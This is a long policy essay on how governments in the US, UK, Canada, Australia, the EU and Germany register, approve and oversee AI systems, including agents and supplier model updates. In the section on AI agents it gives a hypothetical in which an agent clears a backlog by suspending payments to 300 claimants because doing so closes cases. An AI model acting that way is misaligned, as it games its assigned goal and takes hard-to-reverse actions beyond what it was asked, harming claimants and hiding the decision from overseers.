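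Since 2025, most Australian agencies have had to publish a transparency statement that describes their use of AI in broad categories, such as workplace productivity or fraud detection, but agencies do not have to list their systems publicly. An MP who reads "fraud detection" knows to ask about it, but can't learn from the statement how many systems there are or whom they flag. Each agency keeps the statement on its own website and must update it as its practices change. Unless somebody saves the old versions, readers can't tell what the agency has added or removed.

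Australia's audit office went beyond these general descriptions at one agency, the tax office. Its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) found 43 AI models in production in May 2024, about three quarters of them without a completed data ethics assessment. The auditors could count the missing assessments only because the tax office had a list of its models.

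### Use that leaves no record

Even a complete register of AI systems would not show how staff used them. A department can truthfully list one AI assistant that 50,000 people use for everything from meeting notes to draft legislation. Britain's Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to check AI output, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which draws on a freedom of information request. A defence minister who signs a policy document has no central record of whether an AI tool wrote part of it.

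The ministry might answer that nobody tracks the use of search engines or spellcheckers either. That is a fair answer when a chatbot summarizes a public report, but it is less persuasive when a paper recommends one option over another, because the minister may want to know whether an analyst or a chatbot compared the options.

American overseers may also struggle to reconstruct how officials used AI. In August 2026 the National Archives, which sets the rules on federal records, told agencies that using AI does not automatically create a record they must keep, and that there was no "one size fits all" approach (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they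 fail to create records of their exchanges with AI.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot to rank 200 grant applications, reads the top 30 and funds 20. If nobody keeps the ranking, a committee could question the official about the 20 winners but could not find out why 170 applications went unread. Officials have always made some choices in their heads or over the telephone without leaving a record. But a chatbot's ranking is already in writing, so keeping it would usually take much less work than taking minutes of a meeting.

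### Who files and who checks

In each of these countries, agencies describe their own systems, and outsiders have checked only some of the descriptions:

| Country | Who files | Who has checked | What a reader would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Each agency | OMB reviews the required fields, and GAO has audited some agencies | Sensitive uses, some common commercial products and DOGE's tools |
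| Britain | The team responsible for the tool | Spending officials, who ask for a commitment to publish | Tools that neither significantly influence decisions nor interact with the public |
| Canada | Each organisation | Academic researchers, from the published text | Anything at the organisations that do not appear |
| Netherlands | Each organisation | The Court of Audit, by survey | In 2024, about 95% of the systems that organisations reported to the auditors |
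| Australia | Each agency | The audit office, at the tax office | Individual systems |

Thorough audits do happen, but they are slow and narrow in scope. Two members of Congress asked for the IRS audit, and GAO worked on it from April 2024 to March 2026. In that time the IRS rewrote its AI policy more than once and lost many of the staff who worked on AI. The June 2025 inventory was nine months old by the time the members read about it.

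Registers can also help outsiders alert ministers and legislators to problems. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford could criticise the Department of Homeland Security in detail because it had published an inventory. Advocacy groups and journalists have the time and knowledge to read such lists. People affected by a system usually don't, and the entry may not help them much anyway. For example, one Canadian system identifies employment insurance cases where recalculating the benefit would change nothing. The register does not list individual cases, so claimants whose payments are too low cannot tell whether the system handled theirs.

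Leaks and protests exposed Mobile Fortify and ID.me's face matching before the inventories did. Both systems point cameras at people, so people notice them. Legislators depend much more on registers and audits to find out about tools that rank files in the background, which are also the easiest for agencies to overlook.

### Counting systems and knowing who approved them

A legislator who finds a system in a register will probably want to know who decided to use it, but hardly any register records this. The fields Das and colleagues list for Canada include the system's name, status, users, data sources, developer, supplier and the organisation that runs it, but not the person who approved it. Britain comes closest, because its template has a field for the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the tool. That official may have inherited the system from whoever approved it,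 and the record need not mention whether a minister was told.

Agencies often know who approved an AI system. At the IRS, managers or executives in a business unit formally approve the resources for a new AI use, and the unit later approves putting it into operation. The 2024 policy also required a central review, which the IRS suspended in March 2025. It restored expert review for high-impact uses in February 2026. Someone therefore signed off on most of these systems, but agencies keep that record internal and give OMB and the public a description of the system.

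Northern Ireland assembly member Patsy McGlone found out who approves AI in government departments by asking the first minister and deputy first minister, who jointly lead the devolved government (*AQW 48759/22-27*, 2026). The ministers replied that a 2024 civil service policy makes an official called the senior information risk owner responsible for approving all use of AI in the official's department. A data protection officer, an IT security officer and a senior official from the team making the request support the risk owner.

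This is a clear line of responsibility, better than most registers offer. It leads to an official whose job title is about information risk and who is well placed to judge whether a tool will leak data. Whether the department should use the tool on the public at all is a different question, and nothing in the reply requires a minister to consider it.

| Case | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
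|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me's face matching: Congress | Yes, after the protests of 2022 | No sign that it did | Yes, by law or through the budget | Yes, to voters |
| Mobile Fortify: Congress | From the press, months before the inventory | Only the agencies' general funding | Yes, by law or through the budget | Yes, to voters |
| Models at the Department for Work and Pensions: its ministers | Yes, once an MP had asked | Probably by general delegation | Yes | Yes |
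| AI in Northern Ireland's Executive Office: its two first ministers | The procedure, but perhaps not each use | No, an official approves each use | Yes, if both agree | Yes |

### Whether better registers are worth the effort

Registers have improved quickly. The US Justice Department listed 241 uses in 2024, a 1,507% increase that implies about 15 the year before (Department of Justice). The Department of Homeland Security's list grew from 67 active uses to 158 and gave more detail about each, which Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called a significant achievement. Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) described the 2024 reports as a major leap in transparency. The number of agencies taking part has risen from 21 to 41 since 2023.

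Part of this growth reflects clearer instructions, as Brookings notes, so it overstates the increase in agencies' use of AI. An agency that goes from 15 entries to 241 in a year has almost certainly found systems it already had, which helps oversight because politicians can now ask about them.

Keeping an AI inventory accurate takes time that agencies could spend on something else. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts, because each review required a meeting with the people who ran the system. Its officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, and they were probably right, since an entry with only a name and a contact still gives a legislator someone to call.

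The reviews need not be very expensive, though. If each took six hours, the IRS could check all 126 entries in 756 hours, less than half a year's work for one person. The agency estimated that its two main AI units spent over $58 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year. Lack of skill was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of money. A reviewer has to understand the systems well enough to notice when two of them share one entry, and the IRS research unit alone had lost 63 people who worked on AI.

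## Rules that return the decision to accountable people

A legislator can learn from a register that an AI system exists, but usually not whether a suitable person approved it. Some governments have therefore made rules about approval. The least demanding rules require agencies to name an official responsible for each system. Others require an assessment before staff use a system, and a few require a vote by elected politicians.

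### Chief AI officers in the United States

American federal agencies follow OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo that replaced the Biden administration's rules. OMB had not replaced it by July 2026. The memo requires each agency to have a chief AI officer and the largest agencies to also have an AI governance board. An official at the deputy secretary level, usually a political appointee, chairs the board.

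The strict rules apply only to high-impact uses. Before staff use such a system, the agency must test it and assess its effects, and someone who did not help develop it must review the assessment. The agency must also train the operators, monitor the results and, when appropriate, give people a way to appeal. An official then signs to accept the risk.

OMB wants that official to be at "the lowest appropriate level", the same phrase that HM Treasury uses for spending decisions. OMB encourages agencies to choose whoever is responsible for the programme's results. That person knows the work and will have to deal with the complaints, but probably also wants the tool. The deputy secretary's board coordinates AI across the agency but need not see any particular use, so the political appointee may never hear of the decision.

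An agency that did not meet the requirements for a high-impact use by 3 April 2026 had to safely stop using the system. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations. The officer must issue the waiver personally and in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. These are good rules for exceptions because a named official has to approve each one and recertify it every year.

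The pilot exemption is looser. An agency can skip the requirements for a pilot if it is "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it, but OMB sets no maximum scale or duration. A trial on 50,000 claimants over 18 months might qualify at one agency but not at another.

The chief AI officer certifies pilots and grants waivers but must also promote AI in the agency, and these jobs can conflict. According to a White House fact sheet reported by MeriTalk, these officers should be "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy. An officer who wants to slow a project down can insist that a use is high-impact, even if the team running it disagrees. But an officer appointed by the agency head to speed up adoption has little reason to do so often.

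The evidence that these rules work is thin. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four agencies' compliance plans. The labour department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, expected to grant no waivers, and the small agency was still working out how to handle them. An agency with no waivers may be meeting every requirement, or it may have classified very few uses as high-impact. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency still needed better classification of high-impact uses and a governance board, more than a year after the deadline for the board (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). People affected by a system cannot enforce the rules in court, because OMB wrote them to govern agencies and they give the public no rights.

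### How an agency avoids the high-impact label

The rules depend on officials classifying a use as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring do not qualify. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that these uses include evaluating applicants. OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for it.

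Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step, but objected that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affect who gets the job, and still escape the safeguards. OPM's reasoning is defensible in theory, although OMB had written that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

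Whether human review returns a decision to an accountable official depends on how thorough and independent the review is. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. An official who spends ten minutes on each application needs about 67 hours, while one who spends a minute on each AI summary needs less than seven. The second official is mostly adopting the AI's view. Staff cuts make the shorter review more likely. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If other agencies are in the same position, they are relying on a check they lack the staff to carry out.

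### Who approves the contract

American law also bars the largest agencies from signing an information technology agreement without the approval of the chief information officer, who runs the agency's IT. OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) restated this rule in March and required monthly reports of approved contracts. The law covers any "contract or other agreement", so it should apply to free trials as well as purchases.

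The reports listed contracts that the chief information officer approved personally, but agencies had to report a contract approved by a subordinate only if the product let the public deal with the government online. A tool that scored benefit claims in the background would not have appeared if a subordinate had approved it. The reports were also due to end in October 2026, after six months, unless OMB extended them.

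OMB can set more detailed contract terms when the President cares about how a system behaves. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to include terms on political neutrality in their contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. Agencies were to amend existing contracts before using an option to extend them. This shows that an elected politician can shape how a purchased system behaves, and that renewal is a practical time to do it. A president or minister could use the same method to limit how many honest claimants a fraud tool may flag.

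Standard terms can help agencies that are too small to negotiate their own. The General Services Administration issued a clause for AI purchases around the end of September 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that people who had commented on earlier versions were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

### Australia's accountable officials

Australia's first policy on government AI took effect in September 2024. It excluded defence and the national intelligence agencies, according to Brookes in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. Other agencies had to appoint an "accountable official" who was accountable for carrying out the policy, which mostly meant reporting and attending meetings. Despite the job title, the policy did not make these officials responsible for their agency's AI uses, according to the *Standard for accountable officials* from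 the Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates government technology.

The government closed much of this gap in a revised policy in December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires an "accountable use case owner" for each use within the policy's scope. The owner must assess the use, monitor it and reassess it when necessary. The agency using the AI records the owner's name and email address in an internal register, along with the risk rating. Agencies must share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months under its *Strategy and oversight*.

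An auditor or a minister could now find out from one document whom to contact about each system, which is more than most public registers offer. Agencies can still blur responsibility under the new rules by splitting ownership between business and technology staff, changing the owner as the system ages and letting the owner delegate the work. Involving both a programme manager and an engineer is sensible, but after a failure each may say the other was responsible for the part that went wrong.

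No minister has to approve anything, and the central agency cannot refuse. An agency that deploys a high-risk system must notify the central agency, but under the standard this notification is not meant to prevent the use. Agencies were given twelve months, until December 2026, to name the owners, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Canada's graded approvals

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, including systems that give a caseworker a score to consider. Before a system goes live, the department answers a long questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publishes the result and places the system in one of four impact levels.

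The level determines how much scrutiny the system gets. At levels I and II, the system can decide without a person involved and needs no special approval. At level III, a person must make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve the system. At level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve it, so the most serious systems go to elected politicians even if they cost little.

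The scoring gives departments an incentive to reduce the harm a system may do, but it can also remove the need for senior approval. The impact score is a percentage of the maximum, and level III starts just above 50%. A department that has taken most of the recommended precautions can deduct 15% from its score, so a system that scores 55% can fall to level II, where the deputy head no longer has to approve it. Many people would accept that for a department that had tested its system thoroughly and planned for appeals, but the officials who fill in the questionnaire are the same ones who want the system.

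Departments must update the assessment when a system's function or scope changes, which should include new uses. The directive does not cover systems in test environments. By 2025, departments had published only a few dozen assessments, far fewer than the number of systems in the national AI register. Many registered systems don't make decisions about people, so these figures do not prove widespread non-compliance, but they suggest that few systems have reached a deputy head, let alone a minister.

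### The EU's duties on public bodies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and many police uses. Before first using most such systems, a public body must assess how they could affect people's fundamental rights. It has to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will supervise the system and what it will do if the harm happens. It then sends the results to a national supervisory authority and registers its use of the system in an EU database. The public cannot see the police and migration entries.

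The public body can start using the system once it has filed the assessment, without the supervisory authority's approval. Authorities can investigate later and order changes. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Public bodies already using a high-risk system by then generally have until 2 August 2030, unless the supplier significantly changes its design in the meantime. A benefits office that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the assessment, while an office that installs one in January 2028 has to do the assessment first. The long transition is reasonable for old systems that would take years to replace, but it also gives offices a reason to install new ones before the deadline.

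Nobody can yet show whether the AI Act's duties work. Their main advantage over the American memo is legal force. A new president can replace OMB's rules with another memo, whereas changing the Act requires approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### Councils that vote on surveillance technology

More than 20 American cities and counties have gone further and required their elected members to vote on surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first such ordinance in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and others followed. Typically, a department that wants the technology must publish a report on its effects and a policy for its use, then win a majority vote at a public meeting. Afterwards, it reports every year on how staff used the technology.

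Many of these ordinances apply to any acquisition, including gifts and borrowed equipment, and to new uses of equipment the city already has. Under such a rule, the policing software that Palantir provided to New Orleans for free would have needed the council's approval. If a council refuses, the department cannot use the technology. Some ordinances also let residents sue.

Councils vote under these rules, but not always as privacy advocates hoped. In August 2023 San Diego's council approved a network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, although the city's privacy advisory board had advised against it. The approval still counts as a success by the four conditions of political ownership. The members knew about the cameras, approved them publicly and had to defend the decision to voters.

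San Diego also shows how heavy the workload can be. Its ordinance covered technology that departments already had, so hundreds of items needed review. A council that spent 20 minutes on each of 300 items would need 100 hours of public meetings. San Diego extended its deadline by three years and then narrowed the ordinance in early 2024. Some of the items were probably trivial, and a definition broad enough to include them leaves less time for the serious ones.

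In March 2024 San Francisco's voters weakened their city's rule, which had required police to win a majority vote of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before using a new surveillance technology. Police can now use one for up to a year before they submit a policy to the board, and can then continue unless a majority votes against it. Under the theory of bureaucratic drift, this should favour the police, because a divided board will leave the technology in place. But voters chose the change themselves, so it is hard to call it an escape from democratic control.

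Police can also avoid a vote by using technology that belongs to someone else. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had received automatic alerts for about two years from face-matching cameras run by a private non-profit group. The city's ordinance allowed facial recognition only in specific searches for suspects in violent crimes, and the council did not know that officers were receiving the alerts. The police chief had paused them shortly before the story appeared.

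In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) compared Seattle's surveillance ordinance with those of five other cities. They saw lessons for overseeing algorithms in general, but noted that these laws focus more on collecting data than on how software analyses it. The laws would usually not cover a benefits office that buys no cameras and scores claimants from its own records.

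### The German ruling on police data analysis

In Germany, a court made politicians decide on police use of automated data analysis. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically analyse their stored data. Hesse's police had been using Palantir's software thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had passed its law but had not started the analysis.

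The court reasoned that linking stored records can reveal new things about people, including some whom nobody suspects, and therefore interferes with their right to control their personal data. The severity of the interference depends on which data the police may use and which methods they may apply. Comparing the names of convicted burglars with recent burglaries is a fairly mild interference, while combining the records of witnesses, victims and bystanders to look for unknown patterns is a severe one. The police need a stronger reason for a more severe analysis, and for the most severe they need a specific danger to a very important interest such as life or liberty.

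Parliament must therefore set the limits itself. It can restrict the data and methods tightly and let police use the analysis quite freely, or it can allow wide-ranging analysis only in grave cases. It can leave technical details to the administration if the administration publishes them. The court was especially wary of self-learning systems. Because the Hamburg and Hesse laws allowed almost any data and method on vague grounds, the court struck down Hamburg's immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its law, which stayed in force with restrictions until then. Hesse passed a new law that summer.

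Under this remedy, police without a valid law may not use the analysis, and anyone it might affect can challenge the law in court without having to prove that a computer searched their name. A civil rights organisation and the people it represented brought the complaint that led to the ruling, and their complaint alerted politicians to the problem in a way they could not ignore.

The requirement for a specific law controls the use of software but has much less effect on buying it. Baden-Württemberg signed its contract with Palantir before its parliament had passed the law. Bavaria's police tested Palantir's software with real people's data before the state had a specific law, and the state's data protection commissioner objected. The requirement also covers only serious interference with basic rights, so a ministry can install a system that answers letters without going to parliament.

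### Ministers' signatures and budget conditions

Outside surveillance and policing, few rules require a minister to approve a particular AI system. Canada's rule for level IV systems is the clearest. Britain's test for novel spending depends on an official's judgement, and Australia's reforms after Robodebt help only if a proposal goes to Cabinet.

Legislatures can also require their approval for contracts above a set value. The budget committee of Germany's federal parliament has a long-standing right to approve defence contracts above €25 million before the ministry signs them. A similar rule in Baden-Württemberg, with a slightly lower limit, would have sent the Palantir contract to members of the state parliament while the state could still withdraw without paying. Like any cost threshold, it would not cover an inexpensive scoring tool.

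Making funding conditional on results would work better for cheap software. A legislature could withhold the second half of a fraud-detection budget until the department reported how many honest claimants its tool had flagged in the first half. To get the money, the department would have to measure the tool's errors, which many agencies have not managed to do for their high-impact systems.

| Decision and office-holder | Knew | Approved | Can reverse | Must answer |
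|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact use in an American department: its secretary | Perhaps, through the board | Not necessarily, since an official accepts the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Level IV system in Canada: Treasury Board ministers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| San Diego's streetlight cameras: the council | Yes | Yes, over its board's objections | Yes, at some cost | Yes |
| New Orleans' face-matching alerts: the council | Not until 2025 | No | Yes, once told | Yes |
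| Hesse's police analysis since 2023: the state parliament | The limits, but not each search | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes |

### Controls built into the software

Each of these remedies depends on officials following a procedure. In *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, Colin McCubbins, a privacy engineer at Google, proposes making computer systems enforce some of the rules. His father, Mathew McCubbins, wrote a 1987 article with two colleagues about political control by procedure, and the son argues that politicians could exert similar control through the infrastructure on which an agency's algorithms run.

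He argues first that algorithms are hard to monitor. Unlike officials, they don't respond to sanctions and can't give reasons for what they did. Publishing the source code doesn't help much, because even the engineers may be unable to explain a complex model's result. The result also depends on the data and on the programs that clean and move it, so an auditor who examines only the algorithm may miss the cause of an error. He concludes that close monitoring is either impossible or too expensive, and that government should instead limit what can run in the first place.

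In his design, agencies would have to run their models in an environment managed by a central body, which keeps a store of programs it has checked. Every dataset carries labels for its source, type and sensitivity, and any copy keeps those labels. A "policy library" holds the rules as code. Before a model runs, a program called the policy runner compares the labels with the rules and can stop the job.

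Suppose a legislature forbids a benefits office from using nationality and family status together when it scores claimants. If an analyst builds a model that uses both, the policy runner finds the two labels, blocks the model and logs the attempt. This enforces the rule without anyone having to complain or an auditor having to find the model later.

The design could also help control changes to settings. McCubbins wants configurations written as code, with a dated copy of every version, so an auditor could see that somebody lowered a score's cutoff from 0.70 to 0.55 on a particular day. The environment could block the new cutoff until a named person approved it. This rule could have sent the decision to a Home Office minister when police chiefs restored the lower match threshold on Britain's police database.

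Colin McCubbins's paper is an unfinished draft without a conclusion, and nobody has tested its design in a government. He admits that the design would be expensive and slow to build, require highly paid specialists and have trouble keeping up with agencies' use of AI. He also warns that a serious failure in one component can undermine the rest. People would have to add many of the labels by hand, and a wrong label would let a forbidden model through.

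An analyst could also follow the rule and defeat its purpose, either deliberately or through carelessness. A model barred from using nationality may learn much the same thing from postcodes and the language of a claimant's letters. Checking the model's inputs will not reveal this, but enforcing a limit on how often the tool wrongly flags people born abroad would, if the office had the data to measure that rate.

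People choose what an algorithm predicts and how it weighs mistakes, so algorithms are less objective than McCubbins suggests when he contrasts their computation with officials' subjective judgements. In his design, people also translate the law into code, which he acknowledges is often subjective and would need debate. The central body would then have much of the real authority, and ministers could depend on its engineers as much as they now depend on suppliers' engineers. Politicians would have to approve the rules in plain language and see tests showing what each rule blocks.

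### What each remedy catches

The remedies work very differently depending on how an AI system enters an agency or changes afterwards:

| Route or decision | Named officials | Assessment before use | Vote by elected politicians | Software controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap purchase, free trial or gift | Catch it if staff report it | Catches serious uses if staff know the rule | Catches surveillance tools at any price | Catch it if it runs on the agency's own systems |
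| Order from another government's contract | Catch it if the IT chief reviews the order | Catches it, though the agency may reuse an earlier assessment | Catches surveillance tools | Catch it if the agency runs the software itself |
| AI feature added to existing software | Often miss it | Catches it only if someone notices the feature | Usually misses it | Miss it if the supplier runs the software |
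| Pilot that becomes permanent | The American rules exempt limited pilots | Canada's applies once the system goes live | Catches it in most cities, but up to a year late in San Francisco | Could stop it on a fixed date |
| Staff member's own chatbot | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |
| Signed contract | Can stop the use but still have to pay | Often comes after the signature | Catches it only if the vote comes first | No effect on the bill |
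| Changed setting | The American rules require a new look after a significant change | Canada's needs an update if the function or scope changes | Catches it only if politicians set a limit | Record it and could block it |

No column covers private chatbots. For embedded features, the best time to act is when the agency signs the main contract, because it can then require the supplier to ask before switching anything on. The UK's National Audit Office suggests that audit committees ask whether accountability is clear for AI inside other companies' products, and how an organisation will decide to stop, extend or redesign a pilot. These questions take almost no effort to ask, but they go to officials and non-executive advisers rather than to ministers.

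Whether a changed setting requires a new review depends a good deal on how agencies interpret OMB's definition of a significant modification, a change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An American agency that lowered a threshold as far as Britain's police chiefs did would struggle to call the change insignificant. It would have to review the system again, but it wouldn't necessarily have to tell a politician.

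Several of these remedies expire. OMB's contract reports were to last six months, and its rules on language models lapse after two years unless its director extends them. But the AI systems usually have no end date, and a high-impact system that meets the requirements can run indefinitely. If each approval lapsed after, say, two years, the agency would have to get approval again to keep the system, and a pilot that nobody had defended would end. The agency would also have a reason to collect evidence while the system was running.

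### The costs of sending decisions upwards

Delay can hurt the people the rules protect. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a program, REACH VET, to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If the department had to wait a year for a vote, some of those veterans might die. Langevin also points out that the program explicitly takes race into account, a choice that many politicians would want to know about. A minister could approve the program for six months and settle the question of race before renewing it, which seems better than a long wait or no decision.

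Commercial staff worry about delay for more ordinary reasons. GovCIO Media's *OMB Memo Forces Agencies to Rethink Procurement Oversight* quotes a source's warning about the rule that chief information officers approve every IT contract: "If approvals become a bottleneck, the policy fails." Slow approvals also tempt staff to use their own accounts, which nobody checks. Answering low-risk requests quickly would avoid some of these problems.

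Forms can also replace judgement. An official who must complete a 60-question assessment for every tool soon learns which answers get it through. Extra reviewers may not help, because each can assume that another has looked carefully. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, describe "accountability overload" in federal technology. People with government experience told them that overlapping roles had made it unclear who was responsible and spread responsibility thinly. A chief information officer, a chief AI officer, a governance board and a budget office may all have a say over the same fraud tool without any of them asking how often it is wrong.

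Ministers would mostly sign without reading if rules sent them every AI system, but selective rules would keep the number manageable. American agencies listed an average of about 11 high-impact uses each in 2025, so an agency head could consider roughly one a month. A few departments have far more than 11, and their heads would need to share the work with other political appointees.

A minister is more likely to read a one-page summary than a 40-page technical assessment before signing. The page could state what the tool decides, how many people it will wrongly affect, which groups bear more of the errors, what happens if the minister refuses, and when the approval lapses. The minister may still sign it unread, but legislators could then ask about a specific number on a page the minister signed, which is much harder to dismiss than a question about a system the minister had never heard of.

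## What changes as AI systems become more capable

A one-page summary suits a tool that does one job, because someone can test the tool on that job and count its mistakes before the minister signs the summary. Many of the language models that agencies now buy have no particular job, and some carry out tasks as well as giving advice. Suppliers also replace these models every few months, so a summary that was accurate when the minister signed it may soon describe a different system.

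### One purchase, many uses

An office that has software to read licence plates must buy something else to write letters, and the new purchase gives a lawyer or an IT specialist a reason to ask questions. A general-purpose model can write, summarise, translate and rank for anyone who can describe what they want. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026), an overview chapter, sorts government uses of AI into 13 categories across policymaking, public services and internal management. One licence for an AI assistant could cover several of these categories.

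Suppose a department approves an AI assistant for meeting notes. One team starts using it to summarise appeals from benefit claimants, then to draft replies, and within six months staff send most of the drafts unchanged. Nobody has signed a new contract or started a software project. Canada's rules call for a new assessment when a system's function changes, but staff may not think they need permission, because the software is the same and only what they type into it has changed.

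Most new uses are harmless, and staff find good ones that no minister would have thought of, so approving each one would be impractical. A department could instead forbid a few uses, such as having an AI assistant draft decisions refusing benefits, and leave the rest to staff. AI companies already do something similar through usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model. A government without its own list relies on the supplier's.

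### Updates from the supplier

An agency's tests of an AI model apply only to the version it tested. Companies that sell online access to models release new versions and eventually withdraw old ones, so an agency can't always keep the version it approved. The new version is usually better on average but may be worse for some claimants, and the agency will find out only if it repeats its tests.

Updating a model can change the effect of a cutoff that a minister has approved. Suppose a benefits office receives 200,000 claims a year and investigates every claim that scores above 0.70. If the old model scored 8% of claims above the cutoff and the new model scores 11% above it, the office would investigate 22,000 claims a year instead of 16,000. The minister's signed approval would still list the correct cutoff.

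*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) points out that governments adopting AI often have to accept a supplier's terms and standard products. Theories of delegation, by contrast, usually assume that the principal sets the terms. The paper adds that taking a task back becomes harder once the staff who knew how to do it have gone. An agency that has lost those staff can complain about a supplier's update but has no in-house alternative to return to.

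Refusing all updates would leave the office with the old model's errors and security holes. A better contract would require the supplier to give notice of each update and keep the old version running for, say, three months. The office could then run both versions on the same past claims and tell the minister if more than an agreed number of claimants would get a different result. A small agency is unlikely to win such terms alone, but a central buyer might.

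### AI agents act first

An AI agent adds a link at the bottom of the chain of delegation. The official who gives it a task becomes its principal, just as the minister is the department's. *New development* (2026), a short article from a research project led by Y. Chandra at City University of Hong Kong, identifies three relationships in which delegation can go wrong: between a person and the AI agent they use, between senior officials and subordinates who work with AI agents, and between the government and the company that builds the agents. In each, the person in charge knows less than usual about the work, and the work may drift from what that person wanted.

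Suppose a junior official tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of address changes. The agent suspends payments to anyone whose new address it can't confirm, because that closes the case. The official and the director see the backlog shrinking quickly. The company that developed the agent may have trained it to finish tasks without considering its use in benefits offices. If a member of parliament asks why 300 people went unpaid, the minister may need weeks to find out, and may learn that no person made the decision.

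Managers have fewer ways to control an AI agent than they have to control a human subordinate. Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives and monitoring, two standard solutions to problems of delegation, have limits when applied to AI agents. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and it can work too fast for people to monitor.

If an AI system only gives advice, a caseworker can catch each mistake before it affects anyone, but staff often check an AI agent's work afterwards. Suppose an agent closes 4,000 cases a day, and staff review 50 of them at random. If it makes a particular mistake in 1 case out of 200, it makes that mistake 20 times a day, but reviewers see it only once every four days on average. If they need three examples before they suspect a pattern, the mistake will have affected about 240 people by then.

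An office could let AI agents act alone on changes that staff can easily undo, such as correcting a postcode, and require approval for those they can't. Stopping a benefit can be hard to undo, because a claimant who misses a rent payment may lose their home before anyone restores the money. An office can also make AI agents log every step, which few caseworkers do, so an auditor could reconstruct what happened if the office kept the log.

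The white paper *The Agentic State* (2025), which advocates a much larger role for AI agents, describes software that runs tenders, negotiates with suppliers and pays for results, so that a purchase takes days. It also predicts that leaders will be able to see for themselves how services are performing, which would help ministers who now depend on briefings. But politicians would have little time to object to a purchase made that quickly.

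AI can also come between ministers and their officials. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI tools that choose documents, summarise them and draft recommendations with intermediaries in imperial China. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to get urgent military messages past a slow civil service. Gradually, the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent. He still made the final decisions, but from a selection that other people had made. A minister who reads only AI summaries would be in a similar position, even if the software had no ambitions of its own.

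Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digital. This fits Niu's idea that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, where voters can't see them, but it fits equally well with efficient administrations having fewer failures. Niu presents the comparison only as a test of plausibility.

### Whether people feel they are losing control

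Wuttke and his co-authors tested how voters react to this kind of delegation. They wrote down their predictions and analysis plan beforehand, then recruited 1,201 people from an online panel chosen to resemble the British population in sex, age and politics. They analysed the answers of 1,198.

Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. In the first, human officials did the work. In the second, AI did routine parts of it and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a paragraph about a risk: that government would come to depend on AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily understand them. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, for example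 whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

| Version | Average sense of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | About 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but government depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | 5.43 |

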